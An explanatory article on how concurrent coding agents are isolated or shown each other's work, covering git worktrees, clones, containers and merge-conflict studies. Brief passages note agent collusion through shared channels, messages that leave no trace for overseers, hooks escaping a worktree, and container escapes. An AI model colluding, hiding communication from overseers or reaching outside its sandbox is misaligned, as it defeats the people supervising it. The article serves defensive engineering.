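# Isolation versus shared visibility when many agents modify the same system concurrently

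## Agents changing one codebase at the same time

A coding agent is an AI model that works on software by using tools to open and edit files, run commands and read the output. Developers now often run several agents on the same codebase at once, and they have to decide how much to separate the agents' work and how much of one another's unfinished work the agents should see. Isolation prevents one agent's unfinished changes from reaching or affecting another agent. Shared visibility lets agents read one another's unfinished changes, plans or messages. Teams of human programmers faced the same decision decades ago, and most of the vocabulary comes from the tools they built.

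### Agents, repositories and tests

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its coding agent, describes the agent's loop of gathering context, acting and verifying. When a user asks it to fix failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again. One request can lead to dozens of such actions.

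When an agent reads a file, the contents go into its context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time. If another agent then changes the file, the first agent is working from an old version. Claude Code adds a note to the conversation when a file the model read earlier changes on disk, but this can only help when the agents work on the same copy of the files.

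The code lives in a repository. GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, compares a repository to a project folder that also stores every file's revision history. Git is the program that tracks the changes. A commit is a saved change to one or more files, with a record of who made it and when. A branch is a parallel version of the repository where a person or an agent can commit changes without changing the main branch that everyone else builds on.

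The author of a branch usually proposes merging it into the main branch by opening a pull request. Other people can then read the changes, approve or reject them, and comment on particular lines. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, this step helps reviewers catch bugs before they reach the main branch and gives the project a record of what changed and why. If two branches changed the same line in different ways, or one edited a file that the other deleted, Git reports a merge conflict that somebody has to resolve.

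A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code and check that it behaves as intended. Many projects run theirs automatically after every commit, a practice called continuous integration. Agents rely heavily on the test suite because it is often their only evidence that an edit worked. But passing tests in one agent's copy of the code give no information about changes that another agent has not yet merged.

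Agents often have changes to the same codebase open at the same time. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. They found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same repository. Some of these agents may have finished long before, leaving their pull requests waiting for a reviewer, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents work simultaneously. It does show how often two agents' changes exist side by side before either reaches the main branch, which is enough for them to clash. The number of possible clashes also grows faster than the number of agents. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) point out in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding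 Agents* that *k* open pull requests form *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so five make 10 pairs and twenty make 190.

### The lost update

The most basic thing that can go wrong has nothing to do with AI. Subversion's *Version Control Basics*, a chapter from the manual of an older version-control system, tells it as a story about two coworkers who edit the same file. With two agents and a settings file it goes like this:

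1. Agent A reads version 1 of the file.
2. Agent B reads version 1 of the file.
3. Agent A adds a timeout setting and writes the file back.
4. Agent B adds a retry setting to the text it read in step 2 and writes the file back.

The file now contains version 1 plus the retry setting. The timeout setting is gone because agent B never saw it. No error appears, because both agents did their tasks correctly and the computer accepted both writes. If agent A had committed its version first, the repository's history would still contain it, and a person who noticed the loss could recover it. In a folder without commits, that version may be unrecoverable.

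*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) lists lost updates among the hazards of running several coding agents in one live directory, for example with one agent working on the architecture, another on the backend and a third on the tests. Zhao's system gives each agent a separate copy of the files and checks that agent's changes against the current files before accepting them. In Zhao's tests, this check caught all ten conflicts in which agents had changed the same lines.

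Version-control systems have long offered two ways to prevent lost updates. One is a lock. In Subversion's example of two coworkers, while Harry is editing a file, Sally can read it but cannot change it until he releases the lock. She has to wait even if she only wants to edit a different part of the file. The other is to give each of them a private copy. If Sally saves first, the repository reports that Harry's copy is out of date, and he has to merge her changes into it before he can save.

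Neither remedy helps when the trouble lies in two different files. Harry can lock one file and Sally another, and if the two files depend on each other their edits may still be incompatible. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of course slides from the University of Texas, turns this into a rule for deciding whether two tasks can safely run in parallel. For each task, list the files it reads (*R*) and the files it writes (*W*). Tasks A and B conflict if

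*W*<sub>A</sub> ∩ (*R*<sub>B</sub> ∪ *W*<sub>B</sub>) ≠ ∅ or *W*<sub>B</sub> ∩ (*R*<sub>A</sub> ∪ *W*<sub>A</sub>) ≠ ∅,

that is, if either task writes a file that the other reads or writes. When both write the same file, a lost update is possible. When one writes a file that the other only reads, the danger is a stale view. Suppose agent A is changing `src/api.py`, which defines how other code may call a component, while agent B reads that file in order to write tests for it. Nobody overwrites anything, and agent B can still end up with tests for an interface that no longer exists.

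The rule is useful but somewhat optimistic. Two tasks can depend on the same assumption without sharing a file, a risk noted in the slides. An agent also often learns which files it needs only as it works, so nobody has the complete lists when they would be most useful.

### Four design choices

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe any arrangement of agents by four choices, which they vary in their ParallACT experiment. The *execution schedule* determines when each agent acts and whether agents work at the same time. The *observation model* determines what each agent can see of the repository and of the other agent's work. The *communication model* covers any exchange of information other than through code changes. The *combination rule* determines how separate changes become one final version.

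Four common arrangements differ on these choices as follows:

| Arrangement | When agents act | What each agent can observe | Messages | How changes combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | At the same time, from the same starting version | Its own copy | None | A merge after the agents finish |
| Turn-taking | One after another | The files as the previous agent left them, sometimes with the edit history | None | Each agent builds on the last result, so there is nothing to merge |
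| Messaging | At the same time, from the same starting version | Its own copy, plus whatever the other agent chooses to tell it | Yes | A merge after the agents finish |
| Shared workspace | At the same time | Every file as soon as another agent writes it | Optional | Continuously, in one set of files |

A shared workspace can be just a folder that several agents write to, where each write to a file replaces the one before it. In *AgentRoom* (2026), by contrast, software merges simultaneous writes character by character within two seconds, and any file that one agent writes is immediately visible to the others. Agents can also claim a file, which stops others from claiming it, and broadcast notes to the group.

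As the table shows, turn-taking needs no merge and lets every agent start from up-to-date code, but agents have to wait for their turns. The wait hardly matters with two agents, but with a hundred, as Mediratta and colleagues note, each agent would have to wait for 99 others.

The messaging row shows that isolation and visibility can be combined. The agents' files stay separate, so neither agent can overwrite the other's work, but information still passes between them. *Visualizing Parallel Workspace Activities* (Sarma and van der Hoek, 2003) describes Palantír, a tool that did something similar for human programmers. It left each developer in a separate workspace but showed them which colleagues were changing which files and how large the changes were. Knowing that a peer exists can also be a separate setting. In some of the ParallACT runs, an agent knew that it had a peer but had no way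 to contact it.

*Palantir* (Sarma, Noroozi and Van der Hoek, 2003) called the isolation of developers "both good and bad", and the same holds for agents. Isolation lets each agent work without interference, but it hides incompatible decisions until somebody merges the results. Visibility lets agents notice such decisions earlier and adapt, but they use part of their limited context to follow one another's work, and they may build on or overwrite something half-finished. It also gives them a channel through which they could collude, meaning coordinate towards a goal that conflicts with the whole system's intended goal.

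### One principal or several

How much agents need to see of one another depends partly on their principals, the people or organisations they act for. Mediratta and colleagues illustrate this with two requests about sorting a list. One asks for sorting that ignores upper and lower case, and the other asks for the option of descending order. In Python, the code might start as `sorted(names)`. An agent given only the case request would write `sorted(names, key=str.lower)`, and an agent given only the order request would write `sorted(names, reverse=descending)`. Both edits are correct, but they replace the same line.

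If one principal wants both features, a planner can see both requests before any work starts and ask for a single call, `sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=descending)`. The planner may be a person, a model or an ordinary program. In the UT Austin slides, it works from a task graph, which records what each task needs before it can begin. Agents first agree on an interface. Then one writes the parser, another the documentation and a third the benchmarks, all in parallel. The integration tests start once those are done. The planner does much of the coordination when it divides the work, so the agents may have little need to see one another's work.

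A single principal does not guarantee a good division of work, though. The same slides describe an Anthropic experiment in which sixteen agents spent two weeks writing a C compiler of roughly 100,000 lines. No model scheduled the steps. An agent claimed a task by committing a small file to a shared repository, and had to try again if another agent had claimed the task first. This worked until the goal became compiling the Linux kernel, when every agent hit the same bug and their fixes overlapped. Sixteen agents were no better than one until the experimenters used GCC, an existing compiler, to compile most of the files, so that different agents faced different failures.

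When two agents have separate principals, there may be nobody who knows about both requests. Each agent sees only the task its own developer gave it, and each developer and agent may be unaware that the other pair exists. Mediratta and colleagues argue that collecting all the requests for a central planner becomes impractical in a large organisation, because the planner would have to gather requests from thousands of people, would slow everyone down, and would stop all the work if it failed.

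Xu and colleagues found that in 99.5% of overlapping pairs of pull requests, the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, had written both. This rules out a clash between different companies' agents as the typical case. It is still unclear whether it is more common for one developer to launch both agents or for two developers to happen to use the same product.

### Agents seeing agents, and people seeing agents

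Shared visibility is what agents can see of each other, while oversight visibility is what a human or a monitoring system can see of the agents. A design can have either one without the other, though people easily confuse them because both sound like transparency.

Claude Code comes close to providing visibility only for oversight. According to Anthropic, its sessions are independent, and each starts without the conversation history of earlier ones, apart from some notes the agent saves to a memory file. But the program writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text log on the user's computer. A user running two sessions in separate copies of a repository can therefore read everything both agents did, while neither agent sees what the other is doing.

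One of the message channels in the ParallACT experiment gave each agent an inbox in Redis, a program that keeps data in a computer's memory. Reading the inbox also emptied it. The researchers kept logs, so they could study the conversations afterwards. In a deployment without such logs, two agents could agree on a plan and leave no copy of their messages in the channel for an overseer to find.

Oversight is even harder when two agents work for different developers. Each developer can read their own agent's log, but there may be nobody who can read both, and an incompatibility between the agents' work may not be visible in either log alone. One person can often see both pieces of work for the first time in the pull requests, which contain the changed code and any description the author attached, but not the messages and abandoned attempts that came before.

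## How agents are kept apart

Developers separate agents in four main ways. From weakest to strongest, they tell each agent which files to touch, give it its own working directory, give it its own copy of the repository, or run it in its own container or virtual machine. Even agents in separate containers or virtual machines usually share something.

Agents still share Git's configuration, hooks and stash. The configuration holds settings such as the name and email address that Git attaches to commits. Hooks are scripts that Git runs automatically at set moments, such as just before a commit. The stash is a stack where a developer can put unfinished changes aside and take them back later. Agents also share the computer's databases, passwords and access keys, caches of downloaded software packages, and ports, which are the numbered addresses at which running programs accept connections.

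| Form of separation | What each agent has to itself | What the agents still share |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A list of files to work on | All files, all Git data, and everything else on the computer |
| A worktree each | Files, current branch, changes prepared for the next commit | Git's configuration, hooks, stash and list of branches; databases, ports, credentials, package caches |
| A clone each | The above, plus its own Git configuration, hooks, stash and branches | Databases, ports, credentials, package caches; the repository that all of them push to |
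| A container or virtual machine each | The above, plus its own installed software, running programs and usually ports | The repository that all of them push to; any database, credential or folder that the developer connects |

### Instructions

The weakest form of isolation leaves all the agents in one folder and relies on prompt instructions to keep them apart. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) calls this soft isolation. In its version, a manager agent assigned different files to each worker and warned the workers not to interfere with one another, but the file system did not stop a worker from editing another worker's file.

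Even agents that follow such instructions perfectly can disrupt one another's work. If agent A is halfway through renaming a function when agent B runs the test suite, B's tests fail because of A's edit, and B may look for a bug in its own code. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) describes failures like this one as silent, because an agent does not notice that another has changed the files it depends on.

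### A worktree each

A worktree is a separate working directory attached to the same Git repository, usually with its own branch. The command `git worktree add ../agent-a` creates a folder called `agent-a`, fills it with the project's files and puts it on a new branch of the same name. According to GitHub's *What are git worktrees, and why should I use them?*, the feature dates from 2015 but became popular only recently, as developers began running many AI sessions in parallel. Worktrees are now the default for new sessions in GitHub's Copilot app.

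Inside the new folder, `.git` is a short text file that points to the main repository, where most of Git's data stays. According to Git's manual, each worktree has some data of its own, chiefly `HEAD`, which records the branch or commit the folder is on, and the index, which holds the changes prepared for the next commit. All worktrees share branches, the stash, hooks and, by default, configuration.

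Chaplinsky (2026), in *Git worktrees are not an isolation boundary for coding agents*, demonstrated what this allows:

- A hook installed from inside a worktree ran with the developer's own permissions the next time the developer committed in the main folder.
- A change of email address made in a worktree appeared on the developer's next commit in the main folder.
- When agent A put its unfinished work in the stash, agent B's ordinary command for retrieving stashed work moved it into B's folder, and A no longer had it.

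Chaplinsky wrote this for the blog of a developer tool called Fletch, so he has an interest in the answer, but Git's manuals document the sharing behind all three demonstrations. Git has an option for separate configuration files, but it helps little because an ordinary `git config` command still writes to the shared one.

The hook matters most for oversight because an agent working in its own worktree can write a script that later runs elsewhere under the developer's account. The developer may believe the agent can damage only its own folder. This can happen without malice, since an agent that installs a hook to format its own code will also change how everyone else's commits work.

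Some tools add their own checks. According to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*, Claude Code blocks an isolated session from editing files or running commands in the main folder, and from redirecting Git to it. It also blocks commands if it cannot determine where Git would act. Git commands in a worktree can still write to the shared `.git` directory, because `git commit` needs to.

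Worktrees also share permissions. If a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a particular command, the approval normally applies in every worktree of the repository and remains after the worktree where it was given is removed. Earlier versions limited such approvals to one worktree. The newer behaviour saves the developer from answering the same question in every session, but a permission granted for one agent's task also applies to all the other agents.

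Anthropic also stopped Claude Code from running filter drivers defined in a repository's own configuration when it creates a worktree. Filter drivers are commands that convert files as Git checks them out. Anthropic made the change because anything able to write to the repository, including the agent, could have added one.

More ordinary problems come from what the agents share outside Git. Díaz and colleagues describe worktrees as isolating code but not runtime. Two agents can have separate files while their test suites empty and refill the same database, so that each makes the other's tests fail. Giving every worktree its own test database, range of ports and settings file prevents this. Credentials, however, are often shared between worktrees. Developers usually keep passwords in a file such as `.env` that Git does not track, so a new worktree lacks it. Claude Code offers a setting that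 copies such files into every worktree it creates, which gives each agent the same password.

Tools that normally isolate agents can also run without isolation. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes an assistant that normally creates a worktree for each task but works directly in the user's folder if, for example, the repository has no commits yet. If Claude Code cannot verify a worktree when resuming an interactive session, it displays a message and continues without isolation. In non-interactive mode, where there may be nobody to read the message, it stops instead.

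### A clone each

A clone is a complete repository with its own `.git` directory, so an agent that edits a hook, changes the email address or uses the stash in its clone affects only that clone. Agents exchange work by pushing commits to a shared repository and pulling each other's commits from it.

Chaplinsky measured the overhead of a properly isolated clone and found it was the same as a worktree's. Until then, he had accepted the usual objection to clones, which is that they copy the project's history as well as its files. A clone can also borrow stored history from another repository instead of copying it, though according to Git's manual the clone is then incomplete without that repository.

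A clone is a folder on the same computer, so unless something else restricts them, agents running under one user account can open each other's clones, use the same saved credentials, and install packages from the same cache.

### A container or virtual machine each

A container gives programs their own file system, processes and network settings. Two agents in separate containers can install different versions of a library, or both start a web server on port 3000, without a clash. Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a single kernel flaw is enough for a program to escape. The paper describes two stronger options. gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the real one, which slows some programs down. Kata Containers runs the agent in a lightweight virtual machine with its own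 kernel. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in the cloud, where agents in the style of OpenAI's Codex run each task in its own sandbox with separate files, restricted network access and limits on computing resources.

How much a container isolates an agent depends on what the developer connects to it. Two agents with the same database password can overwrite each other's records even if they run in separate virtual machines. Chaplinsky explains that using a worktree with a container also weakens the isolation. The worktree needs the main repository's `.git` directory, so the developer has to make that directory available inside the container, and a hook that the agent writes there can later run outside the container. Cloning the repository inside the container avoids this problem.

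Separate copies take up a lot of storage when a project includes large files such as databases or the weights of AI models. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) criticises worktrees for duplicating every file, even those the agent will never change. Its system uses copy-on-write instead. All branches share the same stored files until a branch first writes to one. The system then makes a private copy of that file, which the branch uses for later reads and writes. GitHub mentions a related drawback of worktrees: each one needs its own installed copy of the project's dependencies.

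Weaker isolation is sometimes the better choice. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, used worktrees instead of a container for each project because they were much lighter and isolated the runs well enough. That seems right when the concern is runs accidentally disturbing each other's files. It would be a poor choice for agents that run untrusted code or might deliberately reach outside their folders.

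### Why developers separate agents

The most immediate benefit of isolation is that an agent never has to work around someone else's half-finished edit. Its tests are also easier to interpret. If they passed before the agent started and fail now, its own changes are the likely cause, provided no other agent has changed a shared database or other shared service.

Separation also makes it clear who changed what. Comparing the files before and after a task shows one agent's work if each agent has its own branch, but in a shared folder it mixes together everyone's changes. *KISS Sorcar* describes an assistant that keeps changes separate even when the user has uncommitted edits at the start. The assistant copies those edits into the worktree, so that the agent sees the same code as the user, and saves them there as a baseline commit. At the merge, it replays only what came after the baseline,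 which leaves the user's edits out of the agent's contribution.

Finally, a developer can discard isolated work. Removing a Claude Code worktree deletes its folder and branch with all the work in them, and no other session has to undo anything, so it is practical to ask for several solutions and keep one. Díaz and colleagues imagine three agents that each write a refund feature, which must never issue the same refund twice. One agent's version checks whether a refund exists before inserting it, which can produce a duplicate if two requests arrive together. The reviewer can discard that version immediately and compare the other two.

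The drawback of isolation is that conflicts between agents' changes appear only at the merge. Díaz and colleagues consider this an advantage because Git detects conflicting edits at that point, but Git does not detect changes that merge cleanly and then fail together.

### CAID: a manager and its engineers

Geng and Neubig built a system around worktrees, called CAID (Centralized Asynchronous Isolated Delegation), and compared it with a single agent. One agent acts as the manager and the others as engineers. A run goes like this:

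1. The manager studies the repository and builds a dependency graph. Each node is a unit of work, such as a file, and an arrow *u* → *v* means that *v* depends on *u*. If *C* is the set of units already finished and merged, then *v* is ready when every *u* with an arrow to *v* is in *C*.
2. The manager gets the project into a runnable state, adding empty functions where necessary, and commits the result so that all the engineers start from the same version.
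3. It divides the ready work among the engineers, keeping files that depend heavily on each other with one engineer. Each assignment names the files, the functions to write and their dependencies.
4. Each engineer works in its own worktree. Before it submits a commit, it has to run the relevant tests and fix any failures.
5. The manager tries to merge the commit into the main branch. If there is a conflict, the engineer that made the commit pulls the latest main branch into its worktree, resolves the conflict there and submits again.
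6. The manager updates the graph and hands out whatever has become ready. Engineers with nothing ready wait.

The engineers never see one another's unfinished work, but they receive finished work when their worktrees sync to the latest merged version. The dependency graph partly replaces shared visibility, because an engineer starts only after the files it relies on have been merged and so does not have to guess what they will look like. It makes some sense to have the engineer that made a change repair its conflicts, since it knows what its own change was for, although it has to infer the purpose of the other change from the code. The separation also depends partly on telling the engineers not to commit changes to certain shared files.

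Geng and Neubig used two benchmarks. In Commit0-Lite, agents write 16 Python libraries, given a skeleton and a set of tests, and the score is the average percentage of tests passed. In PaperBench, they reproduce 20 research papers, and another model grades the code. CAID had two engineers on PaperBench and four on Commit0-Lite. In each cell below, the first number is for the single agent and the second is for CAID.

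| Benchmark | Model | Score | API cost | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 → 63.3 | 3.3 → 6.5 | 1,804 → 2,080 |
| PaperBench | MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 → 36.1 | 1.1 → 2.6 | 2,525 → 3,042 |
| PaperBench | GLM 4.7 | 38.0 → 45.4 | 2.8 → 4.7 | 1,178 → 1,449 |
| Commit0-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 → 59.1 | 1.9 → 8.1 | 693 → 1,583 |
| Commit0-Lite | MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 → 57.0 | 1.6 → 4.5 | 752 → 1,909 |
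| Commit0-Lite | GLM 4.7 | 42.9 → 46.5 | 2.5 → 7.3 | 871 → 1,388 |

CAID scored higher in all six comparisons but cost between 1.7 and 4.3 times as much. It was also slower in all six, even though its agents work in parallel. Geng and Neubig explain that the engineer agents' changes enter the main branch one at a time, each after passing its own tests.

The paper's abstract reports gains of 25.6 points on PaperBench and 14.7 on Commit0-Lite, but those are for MiniMax 2.5, the model that gained most on both benchmarks. Most of its PaperBench gain came from 13 papers on which the single agent scored zero. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain was about six points on each benchmark, and the single agent did better on 7 of the 20 PaperBench papers. Five of the six average gains were statistically significant in one-sided tests. The exception was GLM 4.7 on Commit0-Lite.

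It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from coordination and how much from doing more work. On Commit0-Lite with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the single agent averaged 85 iterations and CAID averaged 313. Geng and Neubig doubled the single agent's limit from 100 iterations to 200, which barely helped and sometimes hurt. Many single-agent runs had already ended well before the old limit, and a higher limit doesn't help an agent that stops because it judges its work finished. Several fresh attempts by one agent, at the same total cost as CAID, would have been a stronger baseline.

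Comparing worktrees with soft isolation helps separate their effect from that of delegation. On Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.1 alone, 56.1 with soft isolation and 59.1 with worktrees, so delegation alone accounts for about half the gain. On PaperBench, soft isolation scored 55.5, below both a single agent (57.2) and worktrees (63.3). Geng and Neubig attribute the difference to the tasks. A Commit0 library comes with its file structure in place, whereas on PaperBench the manager has to work out a structure from the paper, and agents sharing a folder interfere with each other's work. The advantage of worktrees may not be general, since *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) found them no better than soft isolation (24.6 against 24.0) and far worse than a shared workspace with checks on each edit (46.2).

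Adding engineers did not reliably improve results either. Commit0-Lite scores were higher with four engineers than with two, but fell with eight. On one library, simpy, four engineers passed 92.1% of the tests and eight passed 44.3%. The manager had given each of the four engineers different files, but it gave several of the eight different functions in the same file, `events.py`, which produced competing versions to merge. On PaperBench, using more than two engineers increased cost and running time but improved results very little.

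The manager's choices could matter as much as keeping the engineers apart. In two CAID runs on another library, minitorch, every engineer had a worktree, but the pass rate was 8.7% in one run and 34.3% in the other. A single agent reached 17.4%. In the worse run, the manager never assigned `autodiff.py`, a file that many of the tests needed.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Anthropic's C compiler project, which the UT Austin slides also describe, used stronger separation than CAID and had no manager. Carlini described the project in February 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked through nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000 in total. They wrote a compiler in Rust that can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

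Each agent had its own container. Inside it, the agent cloned a central repository, worked on its clone, pulled and merged the other agents' changes, and pushed the result back. When a session ended, a simple loop started another in a fresh container. New sessions had no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep progress files in the repository for later sessions to read.

Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder named `current_tasks`, and deleted the file after pushing its work. The files showed the others which task each agent had claimed, and Carlini had built no other way for the agents to communicate. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

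This worked well while there were many separate tests to fix. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent moved on to getting a different open-source program to compile. The Linux kernel was harder to share out because compiling it is one large task, and all sixteen agents got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Their separate containers protected unfinished work but didn't stop them from choosing the same problem, and the claim files didn't help when there was only one problem to claim.

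Carlini's fix was a new test script that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, Claude's compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it failed, Claude's compiler had miscompiled at least one of them, and the script could narrow down which by compiling some of them with GCC instead.

Carlini did not test a single agent working alone for comparison, so the project shows that this arrangement can produce a large program but not how much the parallel work contributed. Combining the agents' code also caused problems. Agents often reimplemented existing functions, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicates. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones, so he added automatic tests that blocked such commits. After Claude's compiler could handle the kernel's files individually, he still had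 to search for pairs that worked separately but failed together.

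## What happens when separate changes are merged

Agents that work in separate copies still have to combine their changes. Most leave this to Git, which merges text without checking what the resulting program does.

### Three-way merging

To merge two branches, Git compares three versions of each file: one from each branch, and the common base, which is the version in the branches' most recent shared commit. Suppose the base holds three settings. Agent A raises the timeout on its branch, and agent B raises the number of retries on another.

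| Common base | Agent A's version | Agent B's version | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `timeout = 10` | `timeout = 30` | `timeout = 10` | `timeout = 30` |
| `format = "json"` | `format = "json"` | `format = "json"` | `format = "json"` |
| `retries = 1` | `retries = 1` | `retries = 3` | `retries = 3` |

Git applies four rules:

1. If neither agent changed a line, Git keeps it.
2. If only one agent changed it, Git takes the changed version.
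3. If both agents made the same change, Git makes it once.
4. If the agents changed it in different ways, Git reports a conflict.

Without the base, Git would find a timeout of 30 in one file and 10 in the other, and could not determine whether agent A had raised it or agent B had lowered it.

Rule 4 produces a textual conflict, a merge failure in which two changes edit the same or adjoining lines and the tool cannot combine them. If agent B had set the timeout to 60, Git would have written both values into the file and stopped:

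```
<<<<<<< HEAD
timeout = 30
=======
timeout = 60
>>>>>>> agent-b
```

A person or an agent then has to replace these lines with the right one. According to *Advanced Merging*, a chapter of the handbook on Git's website, Git is meant to resolve a merge automatically only when it has one unambiguous result. An optional setting adds the base version to the markers, which would show here that both agents wanted a timeout longer than 10. Sometimes the right answer is on neither branch. In the chapter's example, the base prints "hello world", one branch changes it to "hola world" and the other to "hello mundo", and the person resolving the conflict writes "hola mundo".

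Other textual conflicts involve no disagreement. In another of the chapter's examples, one branch converts a file's line endings from Unix to DOS form. Git treats every line as changed, so it reports a conflict when the other branch has only added a comment. An agent that runs a code formatter over a whole file can cause the same problem. Git's option to ignore differences in spacing resolves the line-ending conflict. An automated pipeline might use the option that settles every conflict in favour of one branch, but this silently drops the other agent's conflicting edits from the merged version, much like a lost update.

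Git also reports conflicts over whole files. In a modify/delete conflict, one agent edits a file that the other has deleted. In an add/add conflict, both agents create a file with the same name but different contents.

### How often agents' changes conflict

Researchers have measured how often textual conflicts occur by merging old GitHub pull requests again. The rates depend heavily on which pull requests they chose.

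| Researchers | What they merged | Share with a textual conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 601 pairs by the same agent product, open at the same time | 19.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | 115 pairs by different agent products, open at the same time | 41.7% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 5,936 pairs that edited a common source file and both reached the main branch | 21.1% |
| Ogenrwot and Businge | 107,026 single pull requests, each with its own target branch | 27.67% |

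The last row comes from *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), which covers agent pull requests that were still open or had been closed without merging. Ogenrwot and Businge tried to merge each one into its target branch, so the conflicting change could have come from a person or another agent. They left out merged pull requests because Git does not record conflicts that were resolved along the way. This could bias the rate in either direction, because some merged pull requests had conflicts that can no longer be counted, while neglected ones had more time to fall behind the main branch. They have not yet run the same procedure on human pull requests from these repositories, so it is hard to say whether 27.67% is high for these projects.

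The rate was about 15% for GitHub's Copilot, 20% for Cursor, 23% for Devin, 26% for Claude Code and 32% for OpenAI's Codex. Codex wrote 69% of the pull requests, so its rate largely determines the overall figure. The ranking may reflect how developers use each product more than how well it writes code, since the products work in different repositories and on changes of different sizes.

Larger pull requests do seem to conflict more often, up to a point. Those that added or deleted about 2 lines had a conflict 9.9% of the time, against nearly 30% for those of about 25 lines. The rate levelled off at about a third for medium-sized changes and fell slightly for the largest. Splitting up agents' work may not help developers avoid conflicts, because it would take about twelve 2-line pull requests to replace one of 25 lines, and each would have a conflict about a third as often.

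The rates of 19.8% and 41.7% in the table suggest that agents from different companies conflict more often than copies of the same agent do. Xu and colleagues reported this as a clear difference, but the same three researchers weakened the claim in a later paper (Subramanian and colleagues). They compared the two kinds of pair within the 60 repositories that had both and found rates of 28.3% and 43.3%. This difference is about a third smaller than the original one and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.078). The particular products in the pairs may explain more of the original difference. Based on how often each product's pull requests conflict with one another, the expected rate for the 115 mixed pairs was 37.4%, not far below the observed 41.7%. The researchers conclude that only a larger comparison within the same repositories could show whether mixing products makes conflicts more likely.

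In Xu and colleagues' sample, 57.6% of the conflicts were over the same part of a file. Another 26.8% were modify/delete, where one agent changed a file that the other deleted, and 15.1% were add/add, where each agent created its own version of the same file. Source code made up 84.4% of the conflicted files, but a few large conflicts heavily influence that figure, since 167 conflicting pairs produced 1,646 conflicted files. Of the pairs, 66.5% involved source code and 19.2% involved the files that list a project's dependencies.

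### Resolving textual conflicts

Subramanian and colleagues also compared both versions of 1,469 conflicting passages with the code that the project ended up with. The final code was exactly the later pull request's version in 49.6% of passages, the earlier one's in 28.4%, and both versions, one after the other, in 12.8%. These groups overlap, and together they cover 76.2% of the passages. The other 23.8% needed something else, as "hola mundo" did. A tool that always took the later pull request's version would therefore differ from the project's decision about half the time.

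A language model could in principle merge changes better than Git, because it can read both versions and work out what each was for. Mediratta and colleagues tested this in their ParallACT experiment, measuring joint success, the share of trials in which the combined code meets every agent's requirement. On the tasks they classed as contradictory, pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents that worked without knowing about each other had a joint success rate of 14% when Git merged their code and 16% when a model did. The difference was not statistically significant. Models with downloadable weights gained more, going from 9% to 19%. But even their best result from parallel work with a model doing the merge was 28%, against 60% when one agent handed its finished code to the other. By the time of the merge, each agent has already built its solution around its own decisions, so changing the merge method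 fixes only some of the failures.

### Conflicts between pull requests that share no files

The obvious way to prevent conflicts is to keep agents out of each other's files. Subramanian and colleagues tested how well this works with MergeGym, a benchmark they built from agent pull requests. Of 577,045 pairs of pull requests open at the same time, only 42,600 (7.38%) edited a file in common. About two thirds of those pairs shared exactly one file, and about a third shared only files such as documentation and configuration.

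On this evidence, most agents seem to work well in isolation. But of the 167 pairs examined that had textual conflicts, 79 had no edited file in common. In these cases, Git appears to be reporting a conflict in a file that only one agent edited, or neither.

The explanation lies in the history of the branches. A pull request lists the files that differ from its own starting point, whereas a merge compares both branches with their common base, which may be older. For example:

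1. Agent A starts from the main branch and edits a line in `prices.py`.
2. Somebody else merges a different edit to the same line into the main branch.
3. Agent B starts from the updated main branch and edits only `emails.py`.

Agent A's pull request lists `prices.py` and agent B's lists `emails.py`. But the two branches' common base is the version from before step 2, and agent B's branch has since inherited a new version of `prices.py` from the main branch. When Git merges the two branches, it finds different edits to the same line and reports a conflict.

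In 64 of the 79 cases, as in this example, every conflicting file was on exactly one of the two lists. The researchers also tried to rebuild both agents' edits on top of the common base, without the inherited changes. They succeeded for 48 pairs, all of which then merged cleanly. This was expected, because edits to different files cannot overlap, but it confirms the explanation for those pairs. The other 31 were inconclusive, often because an edit no longer fitted the older code.

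In the example, agent A's edit conflicts with the main branch and would do so even if agent B had never existed. Subramanian and colleagues could not check how many of the 79 were like this, because their data did not record what the main branch contained at the time. The figure is therefore not a reliable count of clashes between agents.

It does show that lists of edited files are a poor test of whether two branches will merge cleanly. Predicting a conflict only when the lists overlap would have found at most 88 of the 167 conflicts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model given the same lists, recognised 92% of the conflicts with a shared file but only 2 of the 79 without one. An overlap does not guarantee a conflict either. Of the 5,936 pairs in the earlier table that had edited a common source file, nearly four fifths merged cleanly. File lists also miss duplicated work. Among 6,945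 pairs with nearly identical titles, 79.6% had no file in common, so two agents may have done much the same task in different places.

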